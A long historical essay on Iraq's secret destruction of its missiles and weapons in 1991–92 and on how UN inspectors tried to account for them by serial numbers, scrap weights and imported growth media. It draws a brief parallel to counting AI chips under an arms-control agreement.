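# Iraq's Secret Destruction of Its Weapons, the UN Inspectors' Accounts, and What They Teach About Counting AI Chips

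## 1991 to 1992: the order to disarm and the secret destruction

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed a large part of the missiles, chemical weapons and biological agents that the United Nations had just ordered it to give up. The order required international inspectors to supervise the destruction, but Iraq did it alone, kept few records and admitted nothing until March 1992. It then spent eleven years trying and failing to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone. The American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq's main claims were largely true. A similar difficulty can arise under any agreement that limits how many of something a state may hold, when the state reports that it has got rid of some and no outsider saw it happen.

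Iraq had built its arsenal over two decades. It began its chemical programme in 1968 or 1969, signed its first contract for Scuds, a Soviet ballistic missile, in 1972, and began its biological programme in about 1974, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 led Iraq to move from research to mass production. Iraqi forces used mustard gas and later the nerve agent tabun against Iranian troops, and Iraqi engineers extended the range of the imported Scud-B so that it could reach Tehran. The modified missile, which they called the Al Hussein, flew about 650 km and was first tested successfully in August 1987.

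Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Coalition bombing wrecked the main chemical and missile plants and many thousands of chemical bombs and rockets, but left most of the biological facilities intact.

### What the Security Council ordered

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted by twelve votes to one, with two abstentions. The terms covered all of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and agents, all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and related components and factories. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything it held. It had to admit inspectors to the sites it declared and any others they chose, and accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all these items. Iraq was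 to hand its chemical and biological items to the inspectors, but destroy its missiles itself under their supervision.

The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for this work, and it inspected the missile, chemical and biological programmes until 1998. The Council assigned the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the existing body in Vienna that checks whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Nobody seems to have expected the work to take long, since the resolution allowed forty-five days to draw up a plan and another forty-five, once the Council approved it, to set up the commission and dispose of the weapons.

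The Security Council had banned Iraqi exports, which in practice meant oil, so Iraq stood to lose a good deal of money for as long as the ban lasted. The ban would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every required step. Failing to prove that it had destroyed a weapon therefore counted against Iraq in much the same way as keeping the weapon.

Iraq's first declarations were far from complete, and on 15 August 1991 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the programmes. The phrase became the name of a formal document, the FFCD, which Iraq submitted and revised for years afterwards. The resolution also demanded unrestricted access to sites, equipment, vehicles and records, and the right to fly anywhere over the country. Iraq resisted for some weeks. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records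 that on 6 September Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters, and that later that month it held a group of IAEA inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to give back documents on the nuclear weapons programme.

Resolution 707 also required Iraq to stop concealing, moving or destroying anything connected with the banned programmes. By mid-August Iraq had been secretly blowing up missiles for about a month, and it went on destroying equipment through the autumn and again the following spring. The July destruction broke the rule on supervision, and the later destruction also broke the resolution's explicit order to stop.

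### The material balance

A declaration is only a list, and inspectors need some way to test whether the list is complete. UNSCOM used a material balance: an account that sets everything acquired against everything used, lost, destroyed or still present. In its last full report on disarmament, which reached the public through the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the commission described this approach as the cornerstone of its verification effort. Written out, the sum is

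**made + imported − used − lost − destroyed = should remain**

With invented numbers for a missile force it might run:

- Made and imported: 100
- Used, lost and destroyed: 60 + 5 + 25 = 90
- Should remain: 10

The account balances if the inspectors find ten missiles. If they find none, the ten missiles are "unaccounted for", which means only that there is no evidence that they were used, lost or destroyed. They may still exist, or a clerk may have miscounted the launches in a war several years earlier.

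The account can also balance and still be wrong, because a state can leave twenty missiles out of its declared total and hide those same twenty. UNSCOM acknowledged this weakness. Its tables in the United Nations report started from the totals that Iraq had declared, and the commission had not been able to verify all of them. It also held that Iraq alone was responsible for supplying evidence for both sides of the account.

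An agreement to limit AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, would need the same calculation, because a limit is of little use until someone can work out how many chips to expect a country to have. Chips fail, wear out and go missing, so a government could record some as destroyed or lost, much as Iraq did with its missiles, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe the records.

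### April 1991: what Iraq held back

At the end of the war, the Iraqi presidency collected reports from the armed forces on surviving weapons. So in the spring of 1991 the leadership had something close to the list the Security Council wanted. A high-level committee, which included deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz, decided to hand over only part of it.

UNSCOM pieced this policy together later, partly from Iraq's false declarations. Under it, Iraq would give up some of its weapons, preferably the least modern, and keep the production equipment and technical papers it would need to start again. It would hide its work on VX, its most toxic nerve agent, and its efforts to build long-range missiles at home. It would understate the number and kinds of its special warheads, which were missile warheads made or modified to carry chemical or biological agents. It would deny the biological weapons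 programme altogether.

Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM by 1998, gave the Security Council the resulting figures in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (1998):

| | Declared | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Special warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
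| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

The 85 missiles are about two-thirds of a force of 133. Iraq did not secretly destroy all the chemical munitions it had first held back. According to the United Nations report, Iraq claimed to have destroyed 29,662 munitions on its own, all but 854 of them empty. Some 16,000 of the 46,000 presumably entered Iraq's later declarations in some other way. By 1998 Iraq was also declaring that it had secretly destroyed 165 conventional warheads, about twice the number in Butler's table.

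On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared to the UN Secretary-General that it had no biological weapons. It later admitted that at the time it had 157 biological bombs, 25 biological missile warheads and several thousand litres of agent in storage.

### July 1991: the order

The decision to keep these weapons lasted less than three months. Inspections began in May, and in June Iraqi officials blocked inspectors at two sites and moved equipment out. IAEA inspectors near Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, obtained photographs showing that Iraq still had components for producing nuclear weapons. At the end of June the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA went to Baghdad to demand assurances.

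According to UNSCOM, the high-level committee decided in those same weeks to destroy part of the hidden stock in secret, and in such a way that nobody could later establish exactly what had been destroyed or how much. The inspectors came to call this unilateral destruction, meaning destruction by the inspected state without the supervision that the rules required.

According to UNMOVIC, Iraqi officials said that Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel issued the instructions in early July. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the Military Industrialisation Commission, which controlled the weapons factories, since 1987. The two versions are compatible, since the committee may have made the decision and Kamel passed it down. But the attribution to Kamel calls for some caution. After he defected in 1995, Iraq held him responsible for much else, including the decision to hide the biological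 programme. Yet Lieutenant-General Amer al-Saadi, one of the officials who managed relations with UNSCOM, said in 1998 that Kamel had not been part of the group that made the decisions about the inspectors.

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had kept the weapons for about two months because it feared for the country's existence. It said it then destroyed them because they would "complicate matters and prolong the process", and denied intending to mislead. After 2003, when Iraqi officials had less to lose by answering, American investigators could ask them about their motives again.

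In early July, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the 48 missiles that Iraq had declared. In mid-July, Iraq began destroying its other 85 missiles in secret, and it finished in October.

### Explosives, furnaces and rivers

Crews blew up the missiles and warheads in the desert and buried the wreckage. Butler relayed to the Council Iraq's account of a more elaborate procedure for the components of its home-built missiles. Workers gathered the parts from bombed factories and sorted them. They generally sent damaged parts to foundries, which melted them into ingots and sent those to scrap yards. They blew up usable parts in the desert and buried them. They dumped parts of gyroscopes, the small, precise instruments that help steer a missile, in rivers and canals.

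Iraq destroyed munitions in similar ways. It declared that it had melted 15,000 empty 122 mm rockets, and UNSCOM saw the remains of another 11,500 that Iraq had blown up. In August and September Iraq also disposed of missile propellant, which it put at 137 tonnes of fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, the liquid that allows the fuel to burn.

These methods leave very different evidence for a later investigator. A missile blown apart in the desert still leaves an engine, usually in pieces that a laboratory can identify. A melted component becomes part of an ingot, and the foundries were melting other material at the same time. Gyroscope parts on a river bed are hard to find, and propellant leaves no pieces to count.

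When Iraq explained its policy of secret destruction as a whole, it denied that the purpose was concealment. But according to Butler, it conceded that it had destroyed missile components secretly to hide which parts it had bought or made and how far the programme had got. That concession is hard to reconcile with the general denial, and it probably deserves more weight because it was against Iraq's interest.

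Iraq did not destroy everything it had marked for destruction. In July 1991 it sent ten lorry-loads of undamaged engine components to Al Alam, near Tikrit, to hide them from the inspectors. According to the account Iraq eventually gave, somebody decided after a week to destroy the loads instead. Crews blew up and buried nine of them, and the tenth went to a farm near Baghdad for safekeeping. Iraq also held back the most important tools for making missile airframes and engines. It buried them at a site of the Special Republican Guard, one of the regime's security forces, in a way that would preserve them for later use.

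Iraq's dates were as unreliable as its quantities. For years Iraq said it had destroyed five imported mobile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM marked the spots that Iraqi officials pointed out, checked them in aerial photographs from that month, and found no sign of destruction. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991.

### March 1992: the admission, and more destruction

By the end of 1991 UNSCOM had finished destroying the missiles and missile equipment that Iraq had declared, and had concluded that Iraq must have had more. It told Iraq that it had evidence of retained weapons. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had withheld a considerable quantity, but said it had destroyed all of it the previous summer.

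The admission covered missiles and chemical munitions but not biological weapons. In its first formal disclosure on biological weapons, which a United Nations chronology places in May 1992, Iraq acknowledged only a "defensive" programme. Iraq had said that it had destroyed 45 special warheads, but 25 of them had carried biological agents that it had not declared. To conceal this, it showed inspectors in April 1992 what it presented as the remains of 45 chemical warheads. The inspectors counted 43 nose cones and were to some extent satisfied. Iraq later admitted that it had planted about 25 of them.

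Meanwhile, Iraq was destroying more equipment. In March 1992 Iraqi personnel dug up the buried tools and, by Iraq's account, destroyed them. In April or May other personnel reopened the July 1991 pits at Al Alam, took out the assembled components and sent them for melting. When UNSCOM inspectors visited the site in May, Iraq showed them what was left in the ground but did not mention the components it had just removed.

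Before the war, Iraq imported nine turbo pumps, which force propellant into a missile's combustion chamber, and never used them. It later told UNSCOM that it had blown them up and buried them in the desert in July 1991, then dug them up the next spring and melted them in a foundry. Its list of what it destroyed in July includes only eight pumps.

This second round is harder to understand than the first. Iraq had by now confessed to destroying weapons without supervision, and resolution 707 required it to stop. It could have handed the remaining parts to UNSCOM and had their destruction witnessed. Iraq eventually said that assembled components would have revealed how close it had come to building its own missile engines. That explanation is believable, but it came late. Iraq first admitted in 1996 that it had kept components and tools until the spring of 1992, and it disclosed the re-excavation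 at Al Alam only in late 1997, after UNSCOM had dug there and found far less than Iraq had listed.

### "Entirely unrecorded"

Iraq told the Security Council in a letter of 17 November 1997 that the destruction "was carried out entirely unrecorded". It said nobody had kept written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

The first statement was false if taken literally, and Iraq's own papers contradict it. In late 1995 Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it destroyed, and in November of that year lists of destroyed components. It also produced documents on the destruction of 527 chemical bombs and of the 45 special warheads. But it did not produce a complete record, and some of the papers it handed over were unreliable. According to one of them, 15 special warheads arrived at Nibai, a desert site, on 8 July 1991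 and were destroyed on the 9th. Butler says an aerial photograph of the site from 9 July shows neither warheads nor any destruction.

The second statement is also odd, because supervised destruction was the central demand of the ceasefire and a condition for selling oil again. It makes sense only if Iraq had never meant to admit that the weapons had survived the war, because then it would have had no destruction to prove. UNSCOM reached the same conclusion in the United Nations report, taking the lack of records as a sign that Iraq had intended to continue its concealment.

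### What a witness changes in the sum

The most obvious effect is on the meaning of *destroyed*. When UNSCOM supervised destruction, it recorded the number, place and date from its own observation, and neither the 48 missiles destroyed in early July 1991 nor the 20 tonnes of missile fuel whose destruction it verified that month caused further accounting problems. For the 137 tonnes of fuel that Iraq disposed of alone, UNSCOM repeatedly asked for an inventory but never received one, and the entry was still unresolved when inspections ended in 1998.

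Secret destruction also makes the *made* figure harder to check, because inspectors can't read the weapons' markings or judge their workmanship for evidence of what the factory produced. Iraq maintained that by January 1991 it had not managed to build a single operational missile of its own, but it had melted down the engine parts that might have allowed inspectors to test this claim.

The *imported* figure is the most reliable because the seller has its own records. Iraq's one known supplier of Scuds gave UNSCOM delivery data that included engine serial numbers. But inspectors can't match a serial number to an engine that has been melted.

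Without a witness, a state can declare items used or lost whether or not they were. Iraq first declared several of its imported launchers lost in the war with Iran. In March 1992 it said instead that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991, and five years later it changed the date to October 1991. An inspector present at their destruction would have settled what happened to them and when. Loss is even easier to claim. In 1997 Iraq reported the theft of a heavy trailer of a type suitable for carrying a launcher, and UNSCOM could do little except record the report.

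All of this affects the term *should remain*. When inspectors have witnessed the destruction, that term is a single number, which a search can confirm or refute. In March 1992, before anyone had dug up a fragment, UNSCOM could say only that between zero and 85 of the operational missiles were left, and even that range depended on Iraq having declared the right total.

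## 1992 to 1998: counting missiles by serial number, and melted parts by weight

By November 1997 UNSCOM had narrowed that range from 85 to two for the missiles Iraq had imported, using a list from the supplier, two rounds of digging, and laboratory work in three countries on engine wreckage. It came nowhere near that result for the parts Iraq had bought or made to build its own missiles. UNSCOM's last full report on disarmament, *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), contains both accounts. The same inspectors dealt with the same Iraqi officials in each case, so the difference probably has more to do with the objects and how Iraq had disposed of them.

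### The 819 imported missiles

Iraq declared that it had imported 819 long-range missiles. UNSCOM found nothing to confirm reports of any supplier other than the Soviet Union, and called the supplier's serial numbers essential to the balance. Iraq's account of what became of the missiles, and the evidence for each entry, looked like this:

| Fate | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use before 1980, for instance in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
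| War with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents; outside sources for some firings |
| Tests and development, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents; outside sources for some firings |
| Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; outside sources for nearly all firings |
| Supervised destruction, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Secret destruction, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; engine remains from 83 |
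| **Total** | **819** | |

UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48 missiles and had engine remains from 83 more, together 16 per cent of the total. For the other 686 it relied on Iraqi paperwork. Outside confirmation of that paperwork was good for 1991, though a small discrepancy remained, and patchy for the war with Iran. A one per cent error in the entry for the war with Iran would come to five missiles, more than the number officially missing.

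UNMOVIC reviewed the balance again in 2003 and identified 14 missiles that Iraq said it had used as targets in a project to intercept missiles. Some documents supported the claim, but outside data confirmed only a very small number of launches from that time. UNMOVIC also doubted that Iraq would have used valuable weapons this way, though this argument about motive is fairly weak evidence that the missiles survived. Still, the official gap was only two missiles, and digging at the 1991 destruction sites could not show whether Iraq had fired the other 14, because missiles fired in tests would not be there.

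### Engines from the ground

In December 1996 UNSCOM's experts went to Baghdad and showed that none of their analyses of Iraq's information produced a balance of zero for the missiles left after the Gulf War. They had also hoped to bring laboratory results on the buried wreckage, which a team had started excavating on 6 November. Within eight days the team had moved about half of the remains to UNSCOM's Baghdad centre, ready to be shipped out of Iraq.

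Iraq then refused to let them leave the country. It wanted the analysis done in Iraq, and UNSCOM replied that no Iraqi laboratory was equipped for it. The Security Council deplored the refusal at the end of December, and Iraq gave way in February 1997. In its report that April, UNSCOM (1997) complained of a "meaningless delay of four months".

Meanwhile, in January, a new team extended the search from the burial site to the places where Iraq said it had blown the missiles up, and over two months it found four complete engines that Iraq had never presented. In February the two sides cross-checked serial numbers to make sure they were working from the same data. In March an international group of experts examined every engine and decided what each laboratory should look for. American and French laboratories began work that spring, and Russia also provided facilities.

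By October the laboratories had identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997), an identification could depend on "a key numbered component of an engine". On 21 November the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles had been "effectively accounted for".

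### Why an engine could be counted

A Scud has one engine, so inspectors could count destroyed missiles by counting destroyed engines. The manufacturer had numbered each engine, and the list of numbers came from the supplier, which had no obvious reason to help Iraq hide anything. The explosions nearly always left an identifiable piece, and Iraqi officials could still point out where Iraq had buried the wreckage.

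Without serial numbers, Iraq could have shown inspectors some of the 83 wrecks twice, or passed off engines from old ground tests as engines from the hidden force. Each number matches only one entry on the supplier's list. Inspectors could also use the numbers to check the rest of the balance, because an engine that Iraqi records list as fired in 1988 should not be in a pit dug in 1991.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, recovered Iraqi papers that list the serial numbers of all 819 missiles and what happened to nearly all of them. According to an Iraqi source's diary, engine 878426 flew in a test on 28 December 1990. But its remains turned up in the debris of the secretly destroyed missiles, and tests on them indicated that it had never fired. Engineers had put a different missile's engine into the test vehicle.

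The same papers contain two tallies, one labelled as the declaration and the other as the facts. Iraq apparently based its official account of the secret destruction on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others who saw it or claimed to have seen it. The second tally, based on serial numbers, reached 816, and the swapped engine explained one of the three missing missiles. For the other two, Iraq's notes mention an item that appeared in the debris in 1992 under a different number, and a nozzle whose number was only partly legible. A recheck in 1996 found neither. The Iraq Survey Group considered the account of these two missiles still incomplete. They may well be the two that UNSCOM was missing, and if so, the most likely explanation for the gap is that somebody mislaid two pieces of scrap.

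But an identified engine is evidence only about the engine. In a reply that the United Nations (1997) circulated, Iraq said that UNSCOM was convinced that 817 missile bodies were gone, but not fully convinced about the guidance parts, some of which Iraq might have removed beforehand and used in other missiles. Nobody could rule this out from the engines. This mattered because the guidance parts included gyroscopes, the component Iraq found hardest to make.

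### Launchers

UNSCOM also counted the launchers, warheads and propellant that the missiles needed, partly to check its missile count. If Iraq had kept propellant that only Scud-type missiles could use, it had probably kept some of those missiles too.

The accounting for launchers came closest to that for engines. The supplier confirmed that it had sold Iraq ten mobile launchers for combat and one for training. In August 1997 inspectors identified remains of all ten combat vehicles, along with their launching arms and the stools that support a missile before firing, but not all the other equipment they had carried. Iraq had also built six launchers on heavy imported trailers and made four of them operational. The trailers' supplier confirmed their number, but UNSCOM had only some fragments and Iraqi documents as evidence that Iraq had destroyed the launching equipment on the four operational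 ones. Iraq also declared that it had secretly destroyed 22 sets of launcher control panels, and inspectors saw the remains of some.

The ten lorry-sized launchers were easy to count, but inspectors could not tell from the wrecks when they had been destroyed. Iraq gave the wrong month until the summer of 1997. UNSCOM acknowledged that the corrected date did not change the material accounting, but it wanted to know why Iraq had kept launchers for months after the date it had first given for their destruction. When UNSCOM asked in September 1997, Iraq's deputy prime minister ordered his experts not to discuss it.

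### Warheads

Iraq had imported 819 warheads along with the missiles, and it declared 121 more that it had made itself or had in production. Inspectors began a systematic excavation of warhead remains in August 1997. By June 1998 they had dug up every site Iraq had named, and UNSCOM presumed that they had collected everything there was to find:

| Warheads | Declared | Recovered or accepted |
|---|---|---|
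| Special warheads, secretly destroyed | 45 | 43–45 |
| Imported conventional warheads, destroyed secretly or under supervision | 107 | 83 |
| Home-made warheads of all types, counted by imported rings | 196–200 | 170–180 |

The good result for special warheads is less reliable than it looks, because Iraq had planted false remains and named false hiding places, and laboratories found traces of nerve agent on some fragments. In the other two lines, no remains were found for about 25 imported and 25 home-made conventional warheads. Iraq gave no definite explanation. It may have kept them, destroyed them somewhere else, or counted some twice.

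Records of use were worse for warheads than for missiles. An Iraqi document from December 1997, recovered by the Iraq Survey Group, traces the imported warheads through the papers on each launch and repeatedly notes that those papers give no warhead serial numbers. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had fired 93 missiles in the Gulf War, but could not establish how many carried imported warheads and how many carried home-made ones. Confusion between the two kinds continued during the destruction, so a surplus of one could hide a shortage of the other.

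Iraq made some warheads itself, so inspectors had no supplier to ask about them. Imported rings were a key structural part of each one, and Iraq offered the number of rings it had imported as an upper limit on the number of warheads it could have built. *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008) includes a 1998 UNSCOM briefing that describes this reasoning and the experts' reservations about it. Such a limit is sound as long as nobody can build the item without the part. But the ring count was Iraq's own declaration, and it was close to 200 when Iraq had declared only 121 warheads, so one ring clearly did not mean one warhead. A group of international experts met Iraqi officials in February 1998, found the level of verification unsatisfactory, and asked for production records. Iraq filled in a planning chart but supplied no documents to support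 it.

### Fuel and oxidiser

Scud-type missiles burn a main fuel and an oxidiser that no other Iraqi missile used. A third propellant, the starting fuel, also worked in missiles that Iraq could legally keep, so UNSCOM left it out. Iraq produced no papers to support the amounts it said it had imported, and the account, in tonnes, ran:

| | Main fuel | Oxidiser |
|---|---|---|
| Launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 |
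| Supervised destruction | 20 | 52 |
| Secret destruction | 137 | 407 |
| **Imported** | **818** | **2,895** |

UNSCOM calculated the 661 tonnes, which nobody had measured, from the amount of propellant a missile technically requires and the launches and tests Iraq had recorded. That is about 0.96 tonnes for each of the 686 missiles Iraq had used up. If the true average were five per cent lower, about 33 more tonnes should have been left over, enough for more than thirty missiles. So even an entry that inspectors accepted could be wrong by far more than the two missiles missing from the other account.

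Iraq's attempt to reuse oxidiser further complicated the count. Iraq said that in 1990, after fuelling its missiles, it had collected more than 150 tonnes of oxidiser residue from storage tanks and tried to refurbish it. By Iraq's account, most of it failed the acceptance tests and was disposed of with the other propellants in August 1991. When people can drain off a liquid, mix it and put it back into stock, it may easily appear in two entries or in none.

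In 1991 and 1992 Iraq said that the tanks at the destruction site had been empty. When discussion turned to the propellant balance, it said that nearly half had been full, according to the briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. UNSCOM knew of two inventory diaries covering the period and asked for them, but Iraq maintained that it did not have them. In June 1998 Iraq argued that the question no longer mattered because the fuel lasted only seven years and the oxidiser ten. UNMOVIC later investigated and concluded that both would still be usable.

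### Seven missiles in an inventory

In late 1995, Iraq handed over an inventory of the missiles it had secretly destroyed. It listed seven Iraqi-made missiles in the army's possession as well as the 85 imported ones. Iraq said the seven were missiles, or perhaps only engines, that it had given to the missile forces for training, but it had no document to show this. It said it had destroyed them together with the imported missiles. Inspectors recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles from the sites but found nothing from the seven. Iraq then said it had secretly removed their remains from the debris in the spring of 1992.

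The seven missiles mattered, though they were few compared with 819, because Iraq maintained that it had never managed to build an operational missile. If the seven could fly, that claim was false, and the total from which the balance started was too low. The commission's members made the seven missiles a priority at the November 1997 session where they accepted the figure of 817.

The Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* adds the seven to the 819 and lists nine missiles as unaccounted for. The sum is correct but combines two different problems. UNSCOM knew from the supplier that the two imported missiles had existed and lacked only the wreckage, while for the seven it had an entry in a list and did not know what the entry referred to.

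Physical evidence might have helped even here. Iraq said it had found metal fragments of home-made engines in August 1997, but refused to hand them over because UNSCOM wanted to analyse them abroad. It offered them to UNMOVIC in February 2003, a few weeks before the invasion.

### Parts for missiles that Iraq tried to build

From 1987 Iraq tried to build the Al Hussein from scratch. Early in 1988 the factories received instructions to plan for 1,000 missiles. Project 1728 was the organisation responsible for the engines, and for years Iraq told inspectors that the project's main purpose was to develop welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps.

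UNSCOM soon found that it could not account for the missile bodies, because Iraq had obtained the parts from too many sources and destroyed them in too many ways. It concentrated instead on engines and gyroscopes, reasoning that a gap in the number of fuel tanks would matter little if it had reliable counts of both.

The propellants burn in the combustion chamber, which forms one assembly with the nozzle. Iraq declared that it had made about 80 of these assemblies. It said 54 to 57 had failed inspection, 12 had gone into engines for ground tests, 4 had flown, and 7 to 10 were acceptable but unused in April 1991. It said it had melted practically all of them. But it also told UNSCOM that the number of rejects was not necessarily factual, because it had estimated that number from expected production. Since rejects were the largest entry, estimating them this way would make the account balance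 whether or not it was accurate.

UNSCOM had much better evidence on imports of turbo pumps. Iraq could not make them, and the foreign company that sold them gave UNSCOM its own figures. Iraq had ordered 305. It said that 34 had arrived and that the manufacturer had used up one more in a test, but documents showed that all 35 had reached Iraq. Iraq also said it had used ten of them in ground tests, but UNSCOM had documentary proof that pumps had arrived six months after Iraq claimed to have first used them. So the inspectors knew how many pumps to look for, as they did with the Scuds. But Iraq said it had melted nearly all of them, and the import data was of limited use because nobody could recognise the remains.

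The search began at Al Alam in September 1997. Iraq said it had buried nine lorry-loads there, but everything the inspectors found fit in a single 12-ton vehicle. UNSCOM estimated that this accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components on Iraq's list. Iraq disclosed only after this that it had dug up and melted components in 1992. UNSCOM looked for the melted metal, and when it again found too little, Iraq said that it had thrown the missing items into rivers. Inspectors searched the rivers in July 1998 and recovered 300 to 400 kg.

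### One hundred and eight tonnes

With no prospect of counting chambers and pumps, UNSCOM tried to compare weights. It took everything that Iraq said it had destroyed from the engine programme, tools and dies included, estimated the total at about 108 tonnes, and set this against the scrap:

| Method of destruction | Declared (tonnes) | Scrap and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives at Al Alam, 1991 | 35 | 13.2 tonnes recovered; Iraq said that residents took 6 and that it dug up 15 for melting |
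| Melting in foundries, 1991–92 | 77, including those 15 | 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes |
| Dumping in rivers, 1991 | 2 | 0.3–0.4 tonnes recovered |
| Explosives at Nibai, 1991 | 1 | Small quantities recovered |
| Cutting, 1992 | 8 | Iraq showed the damaged remains |
| **Total, with the 15 tonnes counted once** | **108** | |

The foundry ingots weighed 12 tonnes more than the metal Iraq said it had melted, enough to account for all of it. But the foundries had been melting other things at the same time, and only 24 of the 91 ingots showed any sign of engine parts. If those 24 were of average weight, they weighed about 23 tonnes in total, less than a third of the amount declared. They contained evidence of three of the 35 turbo pumps, and without laboratory analysis nobody could tell where those three had come from. The ingots did not show the traces that inspectors expected from about 80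 combustion chambers.

A balance by weight would have proved less than a count even if the ingots had certainly been genuine. It does not distinguish a kilogram of turbo pump from a kilogram of steel die, so Iraq could have kept every pump and made up the difference with heavy tools. In most cases UNSCOM could not even establish whether recovered metal was related to missiles, and had to take Iraq's word for it.

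The expected weight was uncertain too. In the 1998 briefing that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies published, UNSCOM estimated that Iraq should have melted some 200 tonnes, of which it could verify 50, and that about 100 tonnes had been destroyed at Al Alam. By the final report, the 200-tonne estimate had fallen to 77 and the Al Alam estimate to 35. When the expected weight can fall by more than half, inspectors can't conclude much from whether the scrap matches it.

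UNSCOM could not draw up even a rough balance for the guidance components, because Iraq's lists were incomplete and the way it destroyed the components left too little to examine.

### What Iraq was able to build

The remaining option was to ask what Iraq could have made from the parts, rather than what had become of them. The evidence for this did not have to come from a foundry, since much of the production equipment still existed and the engineers were still there to question. UNSCOM had identified more than a hundred machines from Project 1728, had five of the most specialised destroyed in July 1995, barred eleven from missile work and released most of the others.

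After meeting their Iraqi counterparts in Baghdad in July 1998, international experts judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines for Al Hussein missiles, though it still had production problems. They also judged that Iraq could neither make gyroscopes for its own missiles nor assemble them from foreign parts.

By Iraq's own figures, "limited" might mean ten engines at most. Each engine needs a chamber and a pump, and Iraq declared 7 to 10 acceptable chambers and at least 20 unused pumps in April 1991. The limit would be higher if Iraq could repair some of the rejected chambers, and it depends on the same declarations that UNSCOM had failed to verify.

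Iraq's foreign supply kept gyroscopes from setting a tighter limit. Iraq imported gyroscope parts until November 1991, and in October 1995 it handed over more than a dozen complete gyroscopes that it had kept, enough for at least four Scuds at three per missile. It could also have removed gyroscopes from the imported missiles before blowing them up, which is why UNSCOM's reservation about guidance parts mattered.

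Iraq replied that it had never got as far as producing missiles. It had made four test flights, three of which failed, and it said in the text the United Nations circulated that the components used were Russian-made. UNMOVIC later noted that in 1998 Iraq was still having trouble with a smaller engine based on the same technology, which gives Iraq's argument some support. But UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq could have produced a small number of Scud-type engines from imported pumps and local parts.

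Neither judgement establishes whether any such engines existed. The experts would have reached the same view of Iraq's 1990 abilities whether Iraq had melted every part in 1991 or hidden them all. Inspectors could use the assessment to estimate how large the hidden stock might be and to decide which factories to watch, but not to show that Iraq had disarmed. In the 1998 briefing, UNSCOM accepted that further digging was unlikely to account for all the critical components. It instead asked Iraq for monthly status reports, quality-control records, inventories and destruction certificates.

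## 1994 to 1998: estimating biological agents from imported growth media

Iraq had given UNSCOM a list of missiles to check, but until the summer of 1995 it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme, so inspectors had no declared stock to trace. They worked from Iraq's purchases instead. In 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and its hospitals and laboratories could have used only a small fraction of that.

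Factory visits had not exposed the programme. Iraq had produced most of its biological agents at Al Hakam, which it described as an animal-feed factory. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*, a draft chronology by Guthrie and Perry Robinson (2007), relays a former UNSCOM official's account of a team that toured 30 sites in April 1994. According to the official, the team's internal report concluded that Iraq could not use Al Hakam for weapons because the plant lacked proper containment, and that UNSCOM already knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological work. The official said the report infuriated UNSCOM's own biological weapons analysts.

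### What hospitals could have used

Iraq said it had bought the media for diagnostic tests in hospitals. In UNSCOM's April 1995 *Note by the Secretary-General*, the inspectors compared this claim with Iraq's own figures for hospital use, which totalled less than 200 kg a year nationwide. At that rate, the 39 tonnes would have lasted nearly two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years, in which time hospitals could have used about one tonne.

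Iraq's consumption figures were vague and kept changing, but the comparison did not need to be precise. Even if hospitals had used ten times as much growth medium as Iraq declared, they would have used only about a quarter of the shipment in five years.

Other details also suggested that the media were not meant for hospitals. Hospitals buy media in packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack spoils quickly, but these came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order covered only a few types, and not the ones hospitals used most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But the Ministry of Health kept buying small packs through its own import office, including kilogram quantities of two media only months after the other agency had bought more than two tonnes of the same media.

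UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of growth media still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that riots after the Gulf War had destroyed all of it along with the paperwork. It had sent none to Baghdad or to any other region that had no riots. It also had not resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition. Iraq supported its account with documents showing deliveries to a Ministry of Health store, but later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

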